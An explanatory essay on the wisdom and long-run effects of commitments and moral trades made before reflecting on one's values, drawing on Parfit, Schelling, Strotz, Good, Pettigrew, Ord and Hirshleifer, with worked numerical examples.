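# Commitments and Trades Made Before Reflection on Values, and Their Effect on Long-Run Outcomes

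## What does it mean to commit or trade before reflecting on one's values?

People and states often make binding choices before they have worked out what they value. For example, the founder of a charitable trust may fix its purposes in a deed, or two governments may sign a treaty with no end date. These choices are based on what their makers want at the time, but can stay in force long after those wants have changed. Philosophers and game theorists study when it is wise to make such choices and how much they determine about the distant future.

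### An agreement at three dates

Suppose that two towns, Aston and Barrow, jointly own an uninhabited island of 10,000 hectares. On the first date they sign a treaty that divides it for good, 5,000 hectares each. Aston's half holds an old forest, and most people in Barrow think the forest has value apart from any use. Barrow's half is good pasture, and most people in Aston think it wrong to raise animals for food. So Aston also promises never to fell the forest, and Barrow promises never to keep livestock on the island. Each town deposits a large sum with a neutral bank and forfeits the money if it breaks its promise. Only the two towns together can change the terms.

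The second date is thirty years later, and both towns have spent that time reading and arguing about ethics. Aston's people hold the same view as before. Barrow's people now think that a forest matters only for what it does for human beings, and they would no longer give up grazing land to save one. On the third date, a century after the signing, the forest still stands and no herd grazes on the island. Barrow is still giving up grazing land for something it has stopped valuing, and Aston has no reason to release Barrow from the agreement because it still gets what it bargained for.

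Barrow signed based on its current preferences, meaning what an agent wants now and acts on, whether or not it would still want the same things after more thought. Idealised preferences are what an agent would want after some specified process of learning, argument and reflection. Reflection here means examining one's values and possibly revising them, rather than working out how to achieve them. Barrow's preferences at the signing were unstable, meaning they would probably change under reflection or with time, though the people in the town may not have known this. The swap of clauses was a moral trade, an exchange that parties with different moral views each think makes the world better.

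Each town also precommitted by lodging the money. Precommitment is acting now to remove or penalise options one would otherwise have later. The entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, gives two everyday reasons for it. A credible precommitment changes how others act, as Barrow's deposit helps persuade Aston to leave its trees alone. It also protects people who expect to decide badly in the moment, such as a smoker who throws away the cigarettes because they trust their earlier judgement over their later one. Barrow's position is more awkward, because its later judgement will be based on more thought.

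Contract law has the same difficulty. Most theories of promise and contract hold that these practices enhance people's autonomy. Aditi Bagchi, in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, finds this too optimistic because people keep revising their values and plans, so a binding obligation gives effect to their older values rather than their updated ones. Bagchi considers fickleness a valuable moral feature of persons, though it conflicts with other things they have reason to want.

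Lock-in is the state in which an earlier choice is impossible or prohibitively difficult to undo. It differs from precommitment, and either can occur without the other. A town that makes a promise under threat of a small fine has precommitted but locked in very little. If the town cuts down an ancient forest, it locks in the loss even though it promised nothing. Formation Research's *What Is Lock-In?* defines lock-in risks as the probabilities that features of the world, typically bad elements of human culture, become stable for long periods. A neutral definition suits the island better, because Aston still welcomes the clause that Barrow regrets.

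If the towns had signed for only thirty years, they would have kept some option value, the extra worth of keeping a choice open until one knows more. In work on bargaining over institutions, Cordasco argues that agents who cannot be sure their outlook will stay the same have reason to favour rules that preserve options. But waiting can also be dangerous. If either town could have seized the whole island by fencing it first, both might have hurried to do so. That would have been a commitment race, in which each agent gains by committing before the others, so all commit too early. Finally, Barrow might keep its promise even with no bank to punish it, because it would have chosen that policy before it knew how its own views would turn out. Decision theorists call this updatelessness, which means following the policy one would have chosen before learning one's situation, even when doing so now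 puts one at a disadvantage.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a similar bargain on a far larger scale. In its example, the United States and China each see an even chance that advanced AI will let them take nearly all future resources or leave them with almost nothing. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1, while a treaty signed beforehand would give each side 5,000.

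The essay also distinguishes two kinds of regret. One can judge a deal ex ante, before the parties learn the relevant facts (including what they turn out to value), or ex post, once they have learned them. Someone whose house never burns down may regret the insurance premium ex post, but they knew about that possibility when they paid it. The second kind of regret comes from realising later that one's reasoning was poor from the start. Forethought gives the example of a person who trades away rights to future resources, seeing no use for so much wealth, and later thinks of many uses. Barrow doesn't fit either description well, because it didn't lose a gamble or make an error in pursuing what it then valued. Whether it made a mistake in signing depends on whether its later values are better than its earlier ones.

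### Learning a fact and revising a value

Some changes of mind are plainly improvements. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld asks how to cooperate with agents in distant parts of the universe whom one can never contact, given that their decisions correlate with one's own. Oesterheld called this multiverse-wide superrationality, and it is now known as evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). Anyone who tries it has to decide which of a partner's preferences to serve, a question the paper illustrates with an example. Steve holds a glass of clear liquid, and a passing woman says she is very thirsty and would like to drink from it. She does not know that the water contains poison. Most people would say that Steve should not let her drink. Her stated preference is to drink, but her idealised preference is to leave the glass alone, since her desire would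 probably disappear if she learned about the poison.

The case is easy because the woman's deeper aims don't change. She wants to quench her thirst and go on living, both before and after she hears about the poison, and she learns only that this glass will not help. She can check the correction against aims she already had.

Eating meat is a less clear case. Most people accept it, and Oesterheld suggests that some might change their minds if they knew more about factory farms or about the similarities between human and animal minds. These are facts, like the poison. But visiting a slaughterhouse may also change what a person cares about. And some moral arguments supply no facts. In his drowning-child argument, Peter Singer assumes that the reader would ruin good clothes to pull a child out of a pond, and asks why distance should excuse the reader from saving a child abroad. Someone could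 give more to charity after reading this without having learned anything new about the world. Barrow's change of heart about the forest was of this kind.

When a person's ends change, it is harder to call the change an improvement, because those ends can no longer be used to judge it. Oesterheld describes several ways such a change can go wrong. At the extreme, a scripture might hypnotise its reader into agreement, and nobody would want a partner to "idealise" them with such a text. The order in which a person meets arguments can also matter, and experiments suggest it does even for philosophers. A person who meets one argument early may settle into a position and resist every later argument. If she could have settled into any of several positions, she may have no unique idealised preference.

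People can also be tempted to idealise others' values in a way that brings them closer to their own. Oesterheld imagines a mother who reasons that everyone would put her son before all other children if they spent as much time with him as she has. Even if she is right about the effect of that time, it is a poor reason to favour the boy.

Oesterheld's remedy is to consult an agent's meta-preferences, its preferences about how to revise or idealise its own values. In principle, this distinguishes Barrow's lessons from Barrow's manipulation. If the townspeople learned that a cattle company had paid for thirty years of lectures on the uselessness of forests, many would distrust the view they had reached, even if every lecture was accurate. But Oesterheld concedes that it seems very difficult to find out which procedures a distant agent would approve. People may not know their own meta-preferences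 much better.

### Which reflection counts?

Deferring to a wiser version of oneself is a natural policy for beliefs, and one might hope to do the same for values. *Whose Expected Value?* defends a principle called Ideal Reflection, which says that a person's expectations should match her best guess at what an ideal reasoner with the same evidence would expect. She has reason to trust the ideal reasoner because there are facts about the world that both of them can be right or wrong about. Many philosophers deny that values have any such independent standard. They can still say that people make mistakes about value, if the standard is what those people would care about under better conditions.

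The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this view idealising subjectivism. It holds that a thing has intrinsic value relative to an agent if, and only if, the agent would have certain attitudes towards it, such as desiring it or judging it good, after some idealising procedure. It also holds that the thing has that value *because* the agent would have those attitudes. A moral realist, who believes in values independent of anyone's attitudes, could agree that a perfectly informed person would prize the forest, since such a person would see its worth. For the idealising subjectivist, the informed person's attitude gives the forest its worth.

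Carlsmith doubts that the view can supply an authoritative standard, because it is hard to justify the choice of idealisation procedure. One candidate is to give the agent full information. But if Barrow's current knowledge cannot settle what it should value as an end, more knowledge may not settle it either, and two fully informed versions of Barrow might disagree because one of them read the case for wilderness first. If the choice of procedure instead depends on the agent's present attitudes, those attitudes may conflict. They would also be immune from criticism, even if the agent favoured a procedure that excludes unwelcome facts. Basing the choice on the agent's idealised attitudes is circular, and it rules out very few procedures, since competent brainwashing would also leave its victim approving of it.

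So an agent's hypothetical selves can diverge, and there is no neutral rule for choosing among them. Gloor's *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* quotes Carlsmith's conclusion that "you must actively create yourself, often in the here and now." On this view, a better-informed Barrow's verdict is advice that the actual Barrow may accept or reject. Idealised preferences can still be useful. Procedures that give different answers about forests may all imply that the thirsty woman should put down the glass, and even a range of answers can rule out some choices. But "what Barrow would want on reflection" is incomplete until someone specifies which reflection procedure is meant.

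In Gloor's account, a reflection procedure consists of an environment, which is the set of options a person has while she reflects, and a strategy, which is how she would use them. Gloor's favourite environment is a comfortable retreat, perhaps a mansion by a lake, with a superintelligent AI adviser that tries to be neutral about values. There she can talk with simulated philosophers, or run a copy of her younger self that encounters two ethical writers in the opposite order from the one she did, to see whether it ends up with different convictions. At the end, she or a copy she trusts with the decision gives the adviser a precise statement of her values.

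Strategies for reflecting on one's values range from conservative to open-minded. A conservative reasoner decides at the start not to change some convictions, while an open-minded one tries to learn as much as possible before forming any. Gloor thinks neither extreme suits most people. Reflection can't change the views of someone who is completely conservative, and an open-minded person has to form convictions at some point or the reflection never ends.

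The reasoner also has to make some commitments before she enters the retreat. She must decide whom to take with her, knowing that affection for them may sway her, and whether to enhance her own mind, which might produce someone whose judgement she would not now trust. Once inside, she could begin an experiment on the nature of pleasure, forget the question she meant to answer, and spend centuries on pleasure instead. If different runs of the procedure lead her to different values, or if she is still undecided at the end, Gloor calls her values under-defined, meaning that even all the facts about her don't single out one set of values as hers.

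Gloor argues that because setting up the procedure already takes judgement about what to trust, a person qualified to do it may be qualified to form some moral convictions just as early. The argument shows that reflection has to start from some existing judgements. It gives less support to treaties like Barrow's, because a person can abandon a conviction on hearing a better argument, while Barrow would lose its deposit if it abandoned its clause.

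### The puzzle in three claims

The first claim is that an early commitment or trade may be unwise by the values the agent later holds. This claim underlies the common view that consequential, long-lasting agreements should wait until people have had time to reflect, a view that Forethought reports and partly disputes. How often the claim holds depends on how much reflection changes people's values and whether the changed values deserve deference.

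The second claim is that such a choice may still decide the outcome. Barrow came to regret the choice, but no cows were brought to the island. The claim holds only if the agreement survives when a party wants to leave it. The bank and the unanimity rule ensured this here, but many real agreements lack such protection.

If the other two claims hold, so does the third, that a forecast based only on idealised preferences can fail. Forecasters disagree about how much weight such preferences deserve, but the island example makes the risk clear. Someone who knew at the signing exactly what both towns would think after thirty years of argument, but did not know about the treaty, would have wrongly expected cattle on Barrow's half.

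## When is it a mistake to bind a later self who will have thought more?

Whether it is unwise to bind oneself early depends heavily on why one expects to change. A drinker who expects to want a third glass tonight has good reason to leave her car keys with a friend, because she expects her judgment to get worse. A student who expects two years of reading to improve her judgment and change her view of animals would be foolish to sign away her chance to act on the new view.

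### Temptation

The usual example of wise self-binding comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens but knows their song will lure him to his death, so he tells his crew to tie him to the mast and tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story as a model of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), though he later doubted how far it extends to constitutions. George Ainslie, who studies impulse control, recalls an earlier, everyday example in *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, where he says that Alfred Marshall saw poor families buy coal and alcohol in small, expensive amounts rather than keep a stock at home. Ainslie credits the economist Robert Strotz with the first theory of why anyone would need such devices.

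In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), Strotz imagines a person who has a fixed stock of goods to use up over several years. She gives each year a weight that depends on how far off it is, say 1 for the present year, 0.5 for the next and 0.4 for the one after. In 1956 she gives 1957 and 1958 similar weights, 0.5 and 0.4, and plans accordingly. In 1957 those weights become 1 and 0.5, so she spends much of what she had meant to save. She has learned nothing new, and her circumstances are as she expected. Strotz shows that she will keep to her plans only if the weights fall by the same proportion every year, as with 1, 0.5 and 0.25, because any two future years then keep the same relative importance as they draw nearer.

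A person who foresees this conflict can precommit. She might join a savings scheme with a poor rate of return because it ties up her money. Strotz took his salary over twelve months instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. Otherwise she can plan consistently, which means discarding any plan she knows she would break and choosing the best of the rest. Strotz thinks the real puzzle is why people don't precommit more often. He answers that they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, so they will also give something up to keep their options open.

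Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, uses a hotel room example to distinguish ordinary planning from self-command. Two travellers each know they will want to watch a late film. One asks for a room with a television so that she can watch it, and the other asks for a room without one so that she can't. The first wants her later preferences to govern her later choice, and the second wants to prevent that. The example describes what each traveller wants now, but it doesn't show that the second is right to want it.

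Schelling's hardest example is Captain Ahab, who in an old film of *Moby Dick* begs the sailors not to let the blacksmith burn the stump of his leg. They hold him down, he lives, and he seems to bear no grudge. Schelling first thought this was an easy case, then became less sure. A patient who thanks his rescuers might take back his thanks on hearing that the other leg needs burning too. Schelling also notices that he writes about getting up in the morning only when he is awake, so the self who would rather stay in bed has no part in the argument. He concludes that he is siding with the Ahab who wants to live, and has no way to weigh that Ahab's years of life against the pain of the Ahab who is burned.

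Schelling reports Elster's proposal for deciding which of two conflicting selves to favor. Usually only one self plans ahead and tries to constrain the other, which cares only about the episode it is in, and Elster suggests treating the planner as the authentic self. This works for smokers and for Ulysses, but it is little help when the later self can also plan, as Barrow could after thirty years of argument about the forest.

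American law mostly does not settle whether a person's earlier or later self should prevail. Schelling points out that someone who checks into a weight-loss clinic cannot authorise the staff to hold her when she asks to leave, and that nobody can write a will they cannot change. Legal safeguards against impulse usually impose a delay, such as a second reading for a bill. A delay blocks brief changes of mind but allows lasting ones, which is roughly right if temptation is short-lived and other changes of mind are not.

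### The young Russian

Some bad changes last, however. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants but knows his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give it away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke the document. He asks her to promise that she never will, even if he begs her, and says that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks as his "corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks her to revoke it.

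Parfit uses the case to ask whether the husband can release his wife from her promise. Normally someone who has received a promise can waive it as long as nothing clouds his judgement, just as a general can cancel his own order even if he told the troops to ignore later ones. The wife can consider herself still bound only if she thinks of the young man her husband once was as a different person, who no longer exists and so cannot release her. Parfit finds this way of thinking natural. He takes a person's identity over time to consist in physical and psychological continuity, which comes in degrees, and he had already applied this view to old commitments in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973).

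Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that the same reasoning undermines the case for the gift. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man had no right to sign away the older man's land, because on Parfit's view a promise binds only the self who makes it. The wife is also twenty years older, so her promise may no longer bind her. Beck's objection applies to self-binding in general, because an agent who disregards her later self's wishes on the grounds that it is a stranger also weakens her claim to decide for it.

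Parfit stipulates that the husband's ideals have faded. Suppose instead that the husband objects to giving the land away, saying that he has run farms for twenty years and has watched peasants on a neighbouring estate lose their new plots to moneylenders within a few harvests. He may have learned something the young man didn't know, or he may have come to enjoy being rich and found a respectable reason for staying so. He could sincerely give the same explanation in either case. His wife might be able to tell the difference after living with him for so long, but the young man has to decide whether to bind himself before there is anything to observe.

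The economist Robert Fogel faced a similar choice after college, when his father offered him a well-paid job in the meat-packing business and pointed out that the extra pay would let him hire several activists in his place. Fogel turned it down and worked for a left-wing youth organisation from 1948 to 1956, because he feared that if he took the job he would give the cause less each year and finally nothing. The economist Robin Hanson recounts this in *Future Self Paternalism* and asks what could justify Fogel's choice, since he should have expected his later self to be just as rational and better informed.

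Hanson puts the same question to the philosopher Toby Ord, who wanted to commit himself to giving at least a tenth of his income to charity. Ord answers that he is guarding mainly against changes in his preferences, and much less against changes in his beliefs. He doesn't claim to know more than his later self, but he thinks that self may care less about doing right. His pledge also lets him stop for a very good reason, though if he stopped for a poor one, he would feel bad and others would think less of him.

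*More On Future Self Paternalism*, a reply to Hanson, explains why it is hard to tell whether a person's values changed through experience or indoctrination. People tend to become more conservative as they age, perhaps because they have seen more of life. But someone who leaves university for a business also spends less time thinking about justice and works among people who expect him to care about profit. The reply adds that, to justify binding his later self, a young man need only be more rational than that self "at his weakest moment", not more rational in general. This is a good reason for a brief commitment that covers a weak moment, but a permanent one, such as a deed giving away an estate, also binds the later self at his best moments.

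Parfit observes that a person who thinks she is growing wiser and can predict a particular change of mind has in effect changed her mind already, because she now thinks the later view is better. This gives a partial test, which probability theory makes sharper for beliefs. Someone who expects only to learn should expect her future confidence, averaged over everything she might learn, to equal her present confidence. Suppose the young Russian is 90% sure that the peasants should have the land, but thinks there is an 80% chance that honest reflection will make him drop the idea completely. His average future confidence is then at most 20%. Either he should be far less sure now, or he doesn't regard the coming change as honest reflection.

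The test detects only inconsistent forecasts, so a man who is confident that age will corrupt him can pass it and still be wrong. Parfit considers two general assumptions, that people grow wiser and that their judgement decays, and thinks neither is more likely to be right. As an example of decay, he mentions poets who make worse and worse selections of their own poems.

Someone in doubt can also make a decision without precommitting. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, points out that a person can revoke a decision as soon as she changes her mind about its merits, while a precommitment still gives her a reason to comply even when the act now looks like a mistake. For Ferrero, acting on an old decision saves the trouble of thinking again, and it is justified only if the agent has grounds to believe that rethinking would lead her to the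 same conclusion. An ordinary decision would suit the student who expects to learn about animals, but not Ulysses, who needs to be bound even after he changes his mind.

### The formal case for waiting

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a rational agent cannot expect to lose by looking at free evidence before she chooses. Suppose a landowner must plant either an orchard or a vineyard. The right one for her soil is worth 100 and the wrong one nothing, and she thinks there is a 60% chance that the soil suits an orchard. If she plants an orchard at once, she can expect 60. If she waits for a free survey that will identify the soil, she can expect 100, since she will plant the right thing either way. In symbols, with X for the evidence and U(a) for the utility of an act a:

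E[ maxₐ E(U(a) | X) ] ≥ maxₐ E[U(a)]

The left side is the expected value of choosing after seeing the evidence, and the right side is the value of the best choice without it. The inequality holds because, whatever the evidence is, she can still make the choice she would have made without it. She gains if some possible result would make a different choice better.

Good's proof assumes that gathering the evidence takes no money, time or effort, that every option keeps its value while the agent waits, and that the agent will update rationally and then choose by the same utility function as before. Ulysses cannot count on updating rationally or keeping the same utility function once he hears the Sirens, so listening unbound is not worth it for him.

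In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied choices in which one option is irreversible. Suppose a government can flood a valley for a reservoir now or decide in ten years. Flooding it now brings 5 in the first decade and 50 after that. The untouched valley brings nothing in the first decade, and after that it will be worth either 90 or 10, with equal chances. The government will know which by then. A planner who uses the average of 50 for the untouched valley will flood it now, since 55 is more than 50. A planner who waits will keep the valley if it proves to be worth 90 and flood it for 50 if it proves to be worth 10, and so can expect 70. Planners who work with averages therefore make irreversible choices too readily, even if they don't mind risk. This argument assumes that the government will learn the valley's worth whether or not it builds. If it could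 learn this only by developing part of the valley, there would be a case for starting.

David Kreps dealt with uncertain tastes in 1979. He considered a person who first chooses a menu and later chooses a dish from it. Suppose she never prefers a smaller menu to a larger one that contains it, and meets a few conditions of consistency. Kreps proved that she then behaves as if she had a list of possible future tastes, s, and valued a menu M by adding up the value of the best dish for each taste:

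V(M) = Σₛ max U(a, s), taking the maximum over the dishes a on M

This defines precisely what it means to give something up for flexibility. But the condition that a larger menu is never worse rules out temptation by assumption. Ulysses would prefer a menu without the Sirens' island, and a dieter may prefer a restaurant without desserts because refusing one takes effort.

Good's theorem applies to learning facts, such as which crop the landowner's soil suits. Reflecting on her values may leave her with a different utility function, and the theorem does not determine which function should be used to evaluate the result. If she defers to her later self, treating its verdict as the best statement of what she should pursue, then reflection works like the soil survey. If she doesn't, her later self is just another person who will use her land. Kreps's formula does not solve this problem, because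 it evaluates each possible future choice by the tastes she would have then. Someone who chooses that way has already accepted that her later tastes should govern the choice.

### An example with 60 and 100

Suppose an agent controls a resource that is worth 100 if she uses it in line with her values and nothing otherwise. She now favours use A. She thinks there is a 60% chance she will still favour A after reflection and a 40% chance she will favour B. She can commit to A now, or wait and let her later self choose.

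| | Expected value by current preferences | Expected value by idealised preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to A now | 100 | 60 |
| Wait | 60 | 100 |

An agent who defers to her idealised preferences should wait, and would pay up to 40, the option value, to keep the choice open. An agent who stands by her current preferences should commit, and would pay up to the same amount to close it. The two agree about every probability, so better forecasts of what reflection will do cannot settle their disagreement.

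Even a deferring agent may sometimes commit. Somebody may offer her a payment g for doing so, and some such offers exist only before the parties have reflected. There may also be a chance q that her later self becomes corrupt, or that someone else takes the resource before she can choose. If the resource is then worth nothing by her idealised preferences, waiting is worth 100(1 − q), and she should commit only if

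60 + g > 100(1 − q).

If nobody pays her, the risk q must be above 40%. If there is no risk, the payment g must be above 40. If the risk is 20%, any payment above 20 is enough.

The agent has to be paid in something she will still value after reflection, and money usually qualifies. Barrow gave up its livestock in return for Aston's promise to spare the forest, which was worth nothing by Barrow's later values. The figure for q also depends on the formula's assumption that a corrupt self always picks the wrong use. If it would pick the right one half the time, the risk of corruption counts for only half as much, and without a payment the agent would need q above 80%.

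In the inequality, the young Russian and his critics disagree about q, the probability that the later self is corrupt. He can accept that a wiser self should overrule him and still sign the deed if he thinks the man who inherits is likely to be corrupt. Hanson, writing about Fogel, sees no good reason for such a high estimate of q. The estimate is also open to abuse, because anyone who dislikes the view their later self is likely to reach can call it corruption.

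The 60% may also be hard to estimate. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as having a child, teach people things they could not have learned otherwise. Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, sets out Paul's argument that people cannot make such choices both rationally and authentically, because choosing authentically requires imagining what each outcome will be like for them, and they lack the experience to do that. Friedman objects that imagination is not the only source of information. People considering having children can talk to parents, and people can prefer not to be eaten by a shark without ever having encountered one. By the same reasoning, the agent could base her 60% on what happened to people who once shared her view and have since reflected. She might be unusual, but standard decision theory lets people act on uncertain estimates.

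### Giving weight to every self

Each column of the table gives one self complete authority. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, looks for a way to divide authority between the selves. In one of his examples, Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He wants to sign now, but knows that once he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children.

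Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, and combining what they value in a weighted average. The present self decides on behalf of them all. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a summary for the Cardiff University blog Open for Debate, he gives weight to future selves because today's decision affects them. Past selves may also get weight if they made sacrifices that put the present self where it is now, and the present self may perhaps favour itself a little. Pettigrew accepts that this does not fix the exact weights.

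In the example, suppose the current self has weight w and the later self 1 − w. Committing scores 100w + 60(1 − w) and waiting scores 60w + 100(1 − w), so committing wins if w is more than one half. This threshold doesn't depend on the 60%. If the agent were 90% sure of still favouring A, the difference between the scores would be smaller, but equal weights would still give a tie. An agent who gives her present self even slightly more weight should therefore commit, which is surprising because weighing both selves sounds like a compromise. With the original 60%, a 20% chance of losing the resource while she waits lowers the threshold to about 28%.

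A past self's preferences can determine whether committing or waiting scores higher. Suppose a younger self went without holidays for years to buy the resource, and that the three selves have equal weights. If the younger self favoured A, committing to A scores 87 and waiting scores 73. If it favoured B, committing to A scores 53 and waiting scores 67. Parfit would probably resist giving past selves this influence. He imagines someone who for fifty years pays into a fund to save Venice, then stops caring about the city. If the person stopped caring because he no longer thinks Venice worth saving, Parfit finds it plausible that he can rationally ignore the old desire, because it rested on a judgement he now rejects.

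Parfit objects to giving future selves equal weight. He borrows Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values risk and strong emotions but expects to value security and status in twenty years. To give both sets of values the same weight, the young man would have to treat his convictions as mere tastes. Parfit calls this irrational if the young man now believes the later values are worthless. The objection is weaker against an agent who holds their current values only tentatively and would welcome correction.

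Pettigrew's collective includes future selves because they will live with the consequences, whereas a deferring agent listens to her later self because it will have thought more. A corrupt self will live with the consequences too, so the young Russian owes something even to the later landlord self he expects to despise. The same reason applies to selves that the decision creates. Pettigrew describes Deborah, who has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. But if she conceives now, she will probably come to love that child so much that she would not swap it for a healthier one. Her later gladness seems a poor reason not to wait.

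The averages also make sense only if 100 means the same to every self. Strotz describes a person over time as "an infinity of individuals", and thinks that weighing their interests raises the same problems as comparing the welfare of different people. Schelling agrees, but adds that people make such comparisons every day because they have to.

Perhaps a rational agent would not let her earlier and later selves disagree. A debate about this grew out of Hanson's notion of pre-rationality. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* explains the notion as a requirement that an agent treat the details of its own creation as information to update on. If a coin toss had fixed someone's initial opinion, she should take that into account before trusting the opinion. Wei Dai, who wrote two posts about Hanson's paper, asked whether the same should apply to values. If it did, an agent who favoured A because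 of an accident of upbringing would have to discount that preference, and rational agents would all end up with much the same values. Dai thought this might mean the requirement was flawed.

Hanson replied that beliefs are about the world, which may stay the same when the believer changes. Values are about the person, so it seems reasonable for them to change when she does. Two people can want different things without either being irrational, and Hanson thought the same was true of one person at two times. This fits the example, where the two columns of the table can conflict without a mistake in either, but it does not help the agent choose between them.

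Another participant argued that people who could easily bind their future selves, and had no direct objection to doing so, would be irrational to let those selves have different preferences. By this argument, the agent in the example should commit to A, because waiting leaves a 40% chance that the resource will go to a use she now opposes. But an agent who defers to her later self does object to binding her, since she wants her later view to prevail if it differs. Someone else replied that a slave owner would also like his slaves to share his preferences, and asked whether people should treat their future selves as slaves.

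With one resource and equal stakes, no compromise can make both the current and later selves better off, because committing takes away as much by idealised preferences as it adds by current ones. So the next reply, that kindness to future selves is no reason to leave the conflict in place because some set of compromise preferences should benefit both, fails in that case. A compromise can help if the selves care about different things. Suppose there are two resources, each with a 60% chance that the agent will still favour A. The first is worth 100 to the current self and 20 to the later one, and the second is worth 20 to the current self and 100 to the later one. If a coin toss decides whether to commit both or leave both open, each self can expect 96. If the agent commits the first and leaves the second open, each can expect 112.

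But only the current self is present to make this bargain. Schelling observes that selves who never exist at the same time can hardly negotiate, so the later self must rely on the earlier one to leave the second resource alone.

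## What can be gained by agreeing before values are settled?

Two people with different moral views may have something to trade, and they can bargain with each other, which one person's earlier and later selves cannot do. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because farm animals suffer. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty, and eats meat mostly because it is convenient. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1% of her income to the poor. Neither would have made their change without the other's, and each thinks the result is well worth the small sacrifice.

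People can trade even when they want opposite things. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and her colleague Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. They agree to send both sums to Oxfam, which they both like. Both can gain from the deal even if each thinks their own side spends money better. Suppose Rebecca believes her campaigners are twice as effective as Christopher's. To her, the two opposed donations together do as much good as $500 given to her side alone. Under the deal, Oxfam would get $2,000, so she should accept if she thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to her campaign.

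Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. If Victoria pays a stranger to give up meat, and only she sees a moral gain in it, that is a moral trade. Two charities that swap a car for a website redesign are not making a moral trade, because their different needs explain the exchange. Some moral trades have taken place on a fairly large scale. Before the American elections of 2000 and 2004, thousands of people used websites to offer vote swaps. A supporter of Ralph Nader in a swing state could vote for Al Gore, and a Gore supporter in a safe state would vote for Nader in return.

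The vote swaps were over in a day, but Victoria and Paul's deal runs for years, so each has to trust that the other is keeping to it. Each also has to trust that the other would not have done the same thing without the deal, which Ord calls counterfactual trust. He thinks contract law cannot provide this trust, and that long agreements make the problem worse. If Paul later decides that animals matter, Victoria will be paying for a change he would have made anyway. Their agreement allows for this, because either can end it at any time.

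### When an agreement works as insurance

Victoria and Paul know what they value when they make their deal. Ord also considers a bargain whose result depends on chance. Two people each have a charitable project for Sunday afternoon. They would achieve more by working together, but each would rather work alone on their own project than help with the other's. Suppose each values working alone on their own project at 5, having help with it at 12, and helping with the other's at 4. If they toss a coin to choose a joint project, each can expect 8. This is a better bet than working alone, even though the loser gets only 4.

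People who have not settled their values can make a similar bet that depends on what they conclude after reflection instead of on a coin toss. They can agree on terms that give each of them more under some of the views they may come to hold and less under others. This is a form of insurance, so they have to agree to it before they know who will need it.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed why the timing matters. Suppose one farmer has a field on a hill and another has one in a valley. Wet and dry years are equally likely. In a wet year the hill yields 100 sacks of grain and the valley none, and in a dry year the valley yields 100 and the hill none. Suppose also that a harvest's value is the square root of the number of sacks, so each extra sack matters less than the one before. A farmer on her own can expect a value of ½√100 + ½√0 = 5. If the two agree to share the harvest equally before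 they know what the weather will be, each is sure of 50 sacks, worth about 7.1.

If a forecaster announces a wet year before they have signed, the hill farmer no longer has any reason to share. A dry forecast would put off the valley farmer in the same way, so a farmer who knows that a forecast is coming can expect only 5 again. Each would give up as many as 25 of her 50 sacks to keep the forecaster quiet until they had signed. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) concluded more generally that, in markets where people can only exchange what they already have, risk-averse people would pay an informed outsider to hold back the news until they had traded. Economists now call this the Hirshleifer effect.

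It doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that every option stays open while the agent learns. Here the forecast takes away the option of sharing.

The conclusion changes if people can use the news to produce more. Suppose the farmer facing a failed harvest can plant a different crop that yields 40 sacks if she hears the forecast in time. Even without sharing, the forecast now gives each farmer ½√100 + ½√40, or about 8.2, which is more than the 7.1 from sharing without a forecast. They do best if they agree to share before hearing the forecast, because each then gets 70 sacks, worth about 8.4.

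Reflection resembles the forecast in both respects. People may learn through reflection that their values give them a lot of use for some resource, or very little, and once they know this they can no longer insure against it. They may also learn how to use the resource better. The farmers' example suggests that people should agree on how to divide resources, then reflect, and then decide how to use their shares. They can't follow this order if the agreement also has to fix how the shares are used, as the treaty between Aston and Barrow did.

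### The hungrier brother

In *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a blog post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Gloor applies the insurance idea to preferences. (MSR is multiverse-wide superrationality, the older name for ECL.) Two brothers share a pizza, and one is hungrier and likes pizza more. An even split seems fair, but chance determined which brother that was. If they had made a rule before they knew, they might have agreed to give the hungrier one more.

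Suppose the pizza has eight slices. The hungrier brother values each slice at 3, and the other brother values each at 1. Beforehand, each brother is equally likely to be the hungrier one.

| Slices for the hungrier brother and the other | Value to the hungrier | Value to the other | What each expects beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 and 2 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| 8 and 0 | 24 | 0 | 12 |

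Before they know who will be hungrier, both brothers should prefer giving the hungrier one six slices and the other two over an equal split. Once they sit down to eat, the less hungry brother sees that the rule has cut his share from 4 to 2, and he wants to go back to halves. He was still right to agree, because it was a good bet even though he lost. Beforehand, giving the hungrier brother all eight slices looks even better, but only because the example assumes that the eighth slice is worth as much as the first. That rule also gives the loser the strongest reason to back out.

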